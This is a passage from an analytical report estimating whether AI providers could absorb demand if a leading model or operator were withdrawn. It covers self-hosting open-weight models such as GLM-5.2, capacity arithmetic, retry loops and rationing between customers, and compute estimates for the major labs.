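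A fleet can have much less spare capacity than its unfilled places for requests suggest. Meta compared its new software with the old on two equal fleets, each of about 600 AMD MI300X GPUs. At busy times, the old software filled a median of only 41 of the 128 places for simultaneous requests on each copy of the model. The new software filled 124 but served only about 9% more requests per GPU. The requests had about 17 input tokens for every output token, so prefill, the processing of input, was already taking up most of the chips' time. The engineers estimate, but have not tested, that the new software would free about 48 of the 600 GPUs.

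Another workload had much more slack, and the new software handled it with 39 H100s instead of 68, or 43% fewer. Meta could free those 29 chips only after building a better way of sending work to its hardware, which a company could hardly do on the day a model is withdrawn. The chips a company owns may also be the wrong kind for the replacement model. For example, two of the freed H100s have 160 GB of memory in total, far too little for GLM-5.2.

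Some start-ups were trying to sublet their servers in December, which suggests that some companies have whole machines idle, at least between training runs. Those machines would be much easier to use than a few percent of spare capacity spread across a busy fleet.

### Buying the same model from a specialist host

A company can use an open-weight model without running it on its own hardware. Artificial Analysis lists 17 companies that sell access to GLM-5.2 through an API, at prices that differ by a factor of up to 6.9. A company that hosts the model has already loaded it and can combine many customers' requests into large batches. If those customers are busy at different hours, the host also needs fewer chips than the customers would need separately. For most companies, buying access from a host is the obvious first choice after a withdrawal, as it was for developers who wanted R1 in February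 2025.

GLM-5.2 has 17 sellers, so no single company can cut off access to it, but the sellers don't have 17 independent stocks of chips. CoreWeave, Nebius and GMI Cloud all sell the model by the token and also rent out GPUs. GMI Cloud offers H200s at $2.60 an hour to companies that want to run the GLM-5 models themselves. Once GMI leases out a server, it can't use that server for its API customers. Adding the hosts' spare capacity to the chips available for rent would therefore count some machines twice.

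A customer who wants guaranteed capacity from a specialist host has to reserve it, which brings back most of the cost of self-hosting.

### Freedom from an operator's permission

Supporters of open-weight models value them partly for the control they give users. In *The Vanishing Moat*, the blogger just-a-tourist argues that a somewhat weaker model running on one's own hardware is far more resilient than a better one that a third party can revoke. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) raises the possibility that businesses could get most of what they need from cheaper models they control.

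The argument is right that customers would still be allowed to run an open-weight model. The order that removed Fable could not have removed a copy of GLM-5.2 from a customer's own servers, although a law against using GLM-5.2 would bind the customer directly. But the argument also assumes that the customer already owns the hardware. A company that starts looking for hardware after the withdrawal may not find any. In spring 2026, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 Hopper GPUs had none, and the example company needs 64 in its cheapest case.

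If many companies ran an open-weight model themselves at the same time, they could make the shortage worse. If a thousand companies each rented one server of eight H200s and used the simplest setup for GLM-5.2, together they would have memory for about 3,000 long coding conversations. A host that linked the same servers in pairs would have memory for about 26,000.

Self-hosting protects a company best if it buys the hardware beforehand and plans to protect only its most urgent work. If a tenth of the work in the chat example were that urgent, protecting it would take ten H200 servers. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* puts the full cost of owning an H200 at $1.41 an hour, so the ten servers would cost about $82,000 a month, though a small buyer would probably pay more. In normal times the servers could run jobs that can wait, which the company would pause in an emergency to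 make room for the urgent work.

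## A worked estimate for the loss of a leading model

Few companies own enough hardware to replace a leading model themselves, so most displaced demand would go to other hosted models. The calculation below roughly estimates how much of that demand the providers could serve. It starts with assumed round numbers and later replaces some of them with estimates for real companies.

Suppose the industry has 100 units of capacity for answering requests. The affected operator has 30 of them and its rivals have 70. Every operator runs at 80% of capacity at the busiest hour, which is the same for all of them, and at 50% at the quietest. No operator can go above 90% without missing its speed targets. All of the affected operator's load comes from the withdrawn model.

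### If the operator keeps running

After a model withdrawal, the operator still has its 30 units, which can safely carry a load of 27. Its load at the busiest hour is 24. If its customers accept another of its models that needs the same amount of computation, the operator can serve everyone with 3 units to spare. The substitute can need up to 1.125 times as much computation (27/24) before the operator runs short.

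Some customers will switch to rivals instead. At the busiest hour the rivals can carry 63 units and already carry 56, so they have room for 7 more, enough for 29% of the operator's users. If half of the users left, the rivals would receive 12 units of work and could not serve 5 of them, while 15 of the operator's usable units sat idle. That many users seem unlikely to leave, since most of Claude Fable 5's traffic apparently stayed with Anthropic in June. But those users had a familiar older model to go back to.

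The rivals' spare capacity is more useful when the substitute needs much more computation than the withdrawn model. If it needs 1.5 times as much, the operator can serve only 18 of the original 24 units of demand, but the rivals have room for 7 and can serve the other 6. Together, they could meet the full demand even if the substitute needed almost 1.6 times as much computation (27/17).

### If the operator stops serving

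In an operator loss, all 24 units of demand shift to the rivals, which still have room for only 7. They can serve 29% of the displaced demand, and the other 17 units go unserved. At the quietest hour, the rivals carry 35 units and have room for 28 more, while the lost operator's users need only 15, so the rivals can serve all of them.

The rivals' 63 usable units must now carry the whole industry's load, so they can serve all of it whenever it is below 63 units. If the load rises and falls smoothly between 50 and 80 units over the day, it is below 63 for about 11 hours in 24. Over a full day, the rivals could serve about 70% of the displaced work without delay.

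Spare capacity at night helps less than the surplus at the quietest hour suggests. The industry's average load over the day is 65 units, so even if every request could wait for a free chip, the rivals would fall short by an average of 2 units, about a tenth of the displaced work. The backlog would grow every day until a quiet weekend or people gave up.

Part of the lost operator's service might survive on other companies' machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their own clouds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts these sales at 20–25% of Anthropic's inference revenue in 2025. If a fifth of the load kept running this way, the shortage at the busiest hour would fall from 17 units to 12.2. This could happen after a technical or financial failure, but not under a government order like the one in June, when Amazon cut off Fable too.

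The lost operator's chips would also still exist. Cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and if they could rent 63% of the 30 idle units to the rivals, the shortage would disappear. How quickly they could do this depends on which company had been using the chips. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia GPUs, which almost any provider can run. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's fleet, measured by electrical power, at the end of 2025, and a company whose models have never run on Trainium would first have to adapt its software.

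Anthropic would be better placed to take over OpenAI's chips than OpenAI would be to take over Anthropic's. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds. But Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers, who sell AI products of their own, could "prioritize their own compute needs". Google and Microsoft would have a strong reason to do that after the loss of OpenAI, because they would have many new users of their own to serve.

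### Measures that shrink the shortage

The table shows how much each measure would reduce the 17-unit shortage at the busiest hour if the rivals took only that one. The sizes of the measures are again assumptions.

| Measure | Assumption | Units still short |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17 |
| Displaced users accept a lighter model | It needs half the computation | 5 |
| Work that can wait moves to quieter hours | 15% of all work | 5 |
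| Everyone gets shorter answers | A fifth shorter | 7.7 |
| Rivals suspend free use | 10% of their load | 11.4 |
| Rivals move training chips to inference | A quarter of 70 units | 1.25 |

A lighter model cuts the displaced demand from 24 units to 12. It also stops the backlog from growing, because the average load over the day falls to about 55 units, well below the capacity of 63. Deferring work then becomes much more effective, because only about 7% of the remaining work has to move away from the busiest hour, and there is room for it at night. Without the lighter model, deferring work would still leave the 2-unit shortfall.

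Shorter answers reduce only the decode work. DeepSeek's published figures imply that about 58% of its machines were doing decode, so answers a fifth shorter would have saved roughly 12% of its serving machines. The saving would be smaller for coding agents, which read far more text than they write. A shorter answer may also leave something out and lead the user to ask again.

Suspending free use is the easiest measure to announce, but it would probably free few chips. It would close the gap on its own only if free use made up 30% of the rivals' load. ChatGPT has a very large number of free users, but their short conversations need far less computation than coding agents do. Providers do not publish the share of their load that comes from free use, so the 10% in the table is a guess.

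Better software could reduce the shortage if the rivals installed it before the emergency. Xu and colleagues built a system that lets machines assigned to decode take on some prefill work when they have spare capacity. In tests on two open-weight models, it raised throughput by 16–17% on average. If the rivals' usable capacity rose by 16%, the shortage would fall from 17 units to about 7. Some large providers may already do something similar, in which case their 70 units already include the gain.

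Providers can also buy more capacity, though not on the first day. *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (TMTPost, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third, of which $5 billion went on short-term commitments. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that those commitments cost "significantly more" than multi-year contracts and were the main reason the company made an operating loss. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the same quarter, so much of the new capacity presumably served its own growth. A rival taking in displaced users would need chips for them on top of those its existing customers would soon require.

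### Taking chips from training

AI developers also have a large stock of chips for research and training new models. Suppose the rivals have 70 units of this capacity, as much as they use for inference. Moving a quarter of it to inference would add 17.5 units, of which 15.75 would be usable under the 90% ceiling. The rivals could then take 22.75 of the 24 displaced units, and moving 27% would cover all 24. If the displaced users also accepted the lighter model, moving 8% would be enough.

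The assumed size is reasonable for OpenAI, which divided its 2025 computing power about equally between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent more than half of its computing budget on research and training that year. Inference's share is growing, but Xu and colleagues cite forecasts that it will not overtake training's until after 2027.

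The filing for Anthropic's share sale should give a more recent split, but press accounts of it conflict. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research in the first half of 2026. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports a total of only $8.945 billion for computing and infrastructure in those six months. The larger figure may include other research costs, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic divides its chips.

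Much research work is easy to interrupt. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. A laboratory can stop an experiment and repeat it next month, but it would be more reluctant to pause a long training run on thousands of linked chips a few weeks before a launch.

The transfer would take at least tens of minutes, which is how long Xu and colleagues say it takes to move a machine from one role to another within a serving fleet. A company that already uses its research chips for serving during the working day, as DeepSeek did in early 2025, has much less than 70 units left to move at the busiest hour.

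Rivals would have a financial reason to serve paying customers. Anthropic earned a little over two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, and about $1.70 in the third. Those figures include spending on research computing, so each dollar spent on serving customers must bring in more. But a laboratory that stops a quarter of its research risks falling behind on its next model, and that risk grows with time. Rivals might well use a quarter of their research chips to serve customers for two weeks. They would be much less likely to do so for six months, and by then they could have rented more chips.

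### Refused requests and retries

When a service refuses a request, the customer's software often sends it again. If a fraction d of attempts fails, and customers retry a fraction r of the failures, the average number of attempts per task is

1 + dr + (dr)² + … = 1/(1 − dr)

In the operator-loss case, other services can't absorb 17 of the 24 displaced units at the busiest hour, so d is about 0.7. If customers retry 80% of failures, each task takes 2.27 attempts on average.

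This is too low, because the formula holds d constant. The rivals have room for 7 units of the new work however often people ask, so each retry lowers everybody's chance of getting through. Let A be the total number of attempts, in the same units. It equals the original 24 plus 80% of the failures:

A = 24 + 0.8(A − 7)

The solution is A = 92. Each task takes 3.8 attempts on average, and 92% of attempts fail. The rivals serve 7 units, the same as if nobody retried.

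The effect on existing customers depends on where the service refuses requests. A service that turns requests away before they reach the accelerators loses hardly any chip time, but its web servers and login system must still handle almost four times as many requests from newcomers as they would without retries. A service that accepts the requests and lets them time out can complete none of them in time, as Meta found in its overload test.

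### Weaker answers and repeated questions

A provider can also respond to a surge by answering with a weaker model. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) studies mathematically what happens when some users find the weaker answers unsatisfactory and ask again. The formula for attempts per task is the same, but d is now the share of answers that fail to satisfy the user. These attempts use more computing capacity than refusals because each one occupies a chip until the answer is complete.

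In one of Sanabria's examples, a strong model takes 100 milliseconds per request, and a weaker version takes 60 milliseconds and uses half the power. The weaker model fails 60% of the time, and users retry 80% of the failures. Each task needs an average of 1.92 attempts and 115 milliseconds of chip time. The provider's energy use per task falls by 42%, but each task occupies the chips 15% longer. Accounts that record only the cost of each request would show a saving.

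During a surge, switching users to a weaker model can make the queue grow faster. Suppose the strong model can complete 30,000 requests a second and 33,300 arrive, so the queue grows by 3,300 a second. The provider moves everyone to the weaker model, which can complete 50,000 a second. But after 24,000 of those answers each second, the user sends another request. Arrivals rise to 57,300 a second, and the queue grows by 7,300 a second.

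The provider may also have trouble switching back to the strong model. After the surge, when new requests have fallen to 20,000 a second, the strong model would use about 2,000 of the service's 3,000 places. The weaker model uses about 2,300 because users repeat questions. An automatic rule that restores the strong model only when fewer than 2,200 places are in use would therefore never restore it at that request rate.

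The same reasoning applies to the lighter model, which was supposed to cut the displaced load from 24 units to 12. The table shows how repeated questions affect that saving.

| Share of answers that fail | Share of failures retried | Attempts per task | Displaced load, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1.02 | 12.2 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.19 | 14.3 |
| 60% | 80% | 1.92 | 23.1 |
| 70% | 80% | 2.27 | 27.3 |

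A 60% failure rate eliminates almost all of the saving, and at 70% the lighter model needs more capacity than the one it replaced. The break-even point is dr = 1/2.

These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because they count no failed answers from the original model. If a fifth of its answers also failed, the 24 units already include those retries, and the load in the third row falls from 23.1 to 19.4. Sanabria's 60% is also illustrative. A model that failed that often would be a very poor substitute, and the users who moved from Fable to Opus 4.8 in June had presumably been satisfied with Opus the week before. For routine work the second row seems more realistic, and the lighter model then keeps most of its advantage. Hard programming tasks could be closer to the third row, particularly since an agent can keep retrying all night.

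### Who would go without

Moving every customer to a weaker model is wasteful if only some of them would notice. In Sanabria's surge, 30% of the traffic is simple work that the weaker model fails only 5% of the time. If the provider moves only that traffic, and does so before the surge arrives, the whole load takes up 2,940 of the 3,000 places and no queue forms.

Sanabria ranks customers by dividing the cost of moving each one, which is mostly the future business the provider might lose, by the chip time the move frees. Someone converting spreadsheet data, at 1.02 attempts per task, is among the first to move. A researcher who needs the strong model and asks again 90% of the time, at 2.17 attempts per task, is among the last. The provider needs to know what kind of work each request involves, which it can often guess from the account or the prompt.

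Sanabria exaggerates in writing that a congested provider gives customers worse service instead of turning them away, since DeepSeek and Anthropic have both refused many requests. Real allocation also seems cruder than the formula. In a 2026 job advertisement quoted in the paper, Anthropic describes its choices as "only loosely tied to the user outcomes we ultimately care about".

In past shortages, DeepSeek shut out developers without credit, and Anthropic tightened the limits on free users and subscribers. If providers responded the same way to an operator loss, free users and newcomers without a contract would probably suffer most, ordinary subscribers would face tighter limits during the working day, and companies with reserved capacity would be affected least.

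Nearly all the displaced customers would be new to the rival services and have no claim on their chips. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Suppose that businesses also account for 80% of the 24 displaced units, or 19.2. If the rivals suspended free use and gave all the available capacity to these businesses, they could supply 12.6 units at the busiest hour. About a third of the business demand would still go unserved, and the lost operator's individual subscribers would get nothing.

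A provider that follows Sanabria's rule protects its own future income. It would rank a small hospital that spends little below an advertising agency that spends a lot, whatever the harm to patients. Rivals could make exceptions, and *The Law of Stop* proposes a duty to keep essential services running, which would give the hospital a reason to reserve capacity in advance.

### Estimates for real companies

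The 30-unit operator is about the size of OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five large American developers had at the end of 2025, counting both research and inference. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. The last column applies the busiest-hour assumptions to each company, as if all five used the same share of their chips for inference.

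| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% range) | Share of the five | Peak demand the other four could absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 28% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 26% | 36% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 19% | 52% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 16% | 64% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 10% | All |

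On these assumptions, the industry can absorb the loss of any operator that holds up to a ninth of the industry's capacity, even at the busiest hour. Of the five operators, only SpaceXAI had a share that small.

With the others at their central estimates, they could absorb 73% of Anthropic's demand if its true figure lay at the bottom of its range, and 36% if it lay at the top. The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor, about how much power Anthropic's data centres used. That memo put Anthropic at about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic had spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

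The table probably overstates how much demand Meta and SpaceXAI would absorb. Few businesses that lost ChatGPT or Claude would think of them first, and SpaceX now rents many of its chips to Anthropic and Google. If only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic count, the other two could absorb 20% of OpenAI's demand at the busiest hour, or 35% of Anthropic's.

H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure of serving capacity. They compare how many 8-bit arithmetic operations chips can perform per second, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains. This leaves out memory, so an H200 counts as only one H100.

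Anthropic has grown faster than OpenAI since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's computing spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, while OpenAI had committed about $50 billion for the whole of 2026. Anthropic gets fewer chips for the money because its short-term contracts are more expensive, but its share of the five developers' capacity has very likely risen above 19%. The 52% figure is therefore too high for late 2026.

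Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If all five had as many chips in training as in inference, they would have 200 units in total, and the rest of the world would have at least 200 more. The rivals would need only about 19 of those units to cover the shortage. But most of the chips outside the five companies already have other work, such as choosing advertisements or serving Chinese users, and the rest are subject to the rental market's lead times.

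Token counts are a less reliable guide than chip counts to the capacity a rival would need, and an outsider who knew only the token count could be wrong by a factor of ten. OpenAI's API was processing 15 billion tokens a minute at the end of March 2026. At DeepSeek's ratio of tokens to GPUs in February 2025, that would have needed about 50,000 GPUs, or 6% of the roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI had for inference at the end of 2025. ChatGPT's own traffic, larger models and capacity kept for busy hours must account for the rest, in unknown proportions.

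### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the original 30-unit case, in which the rivals serve 29% of the displaced demand at the busiest hour.

| Assumption | Original value | Changed to | Displaced demand served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own chips | Idle | Running an equally demanding substitute | 100% |
| Hour of the day | Busiest | Quietest | 100% |
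| Rivals' training chips moved | None | A quarter | 95% |
| Utilisation at the busiest hour | 80% | 70% or 88% | 67% or 5% |
| Computation the substitute needs | Same | Half or 1.5 times | 58% or 19% |
| Operator's share of capacity | 30% | 20% or 40% | 50% or 19% |
| Highest safe utilisation | 90% | 85% or 95% | 15% or 44% |

The most important factor is whether the operator's chips stay in service. If they do, and the substitute needs no more computing power than the old model, there is enough capacity to absorb the demand at every hour of the day. In theory, there is also enough at quieter hours without those chips, but only until morning.

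This table understates the importance of how much computation the substitute needs, because it describes the loss of an operator. When a model is withdrawn, that computation determines whether there is a shortage. The operator's own chips can meet demand if the substitute needs up to 1.125 times the original computation, and with rivals' help the industry can meet it up to almost 1.6 times. Extra attempts count toward these limits, so if a substitute uses the same computation per answer but needs 1.2 attempts per task instead of one, the operator can't meet demand alone.

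Of the factors outsiders cannot observe, utilisation at the busiest hour has the largest effect on the estimate. If it were eight percentage points higher, rivals would have almost no room for newcomers. Evidence from 2026 suggests that assuming 80% was too optimistic for at least part of the year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that in April the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet full demand, despite record spending. On 30 July OpenAI ran out of capacity for some of its own customers' conversations. Yet earlier that month it had suspended the five-hour limits on its paid plans, so a rival's room for newcomers can evidently change a good deal within a month.
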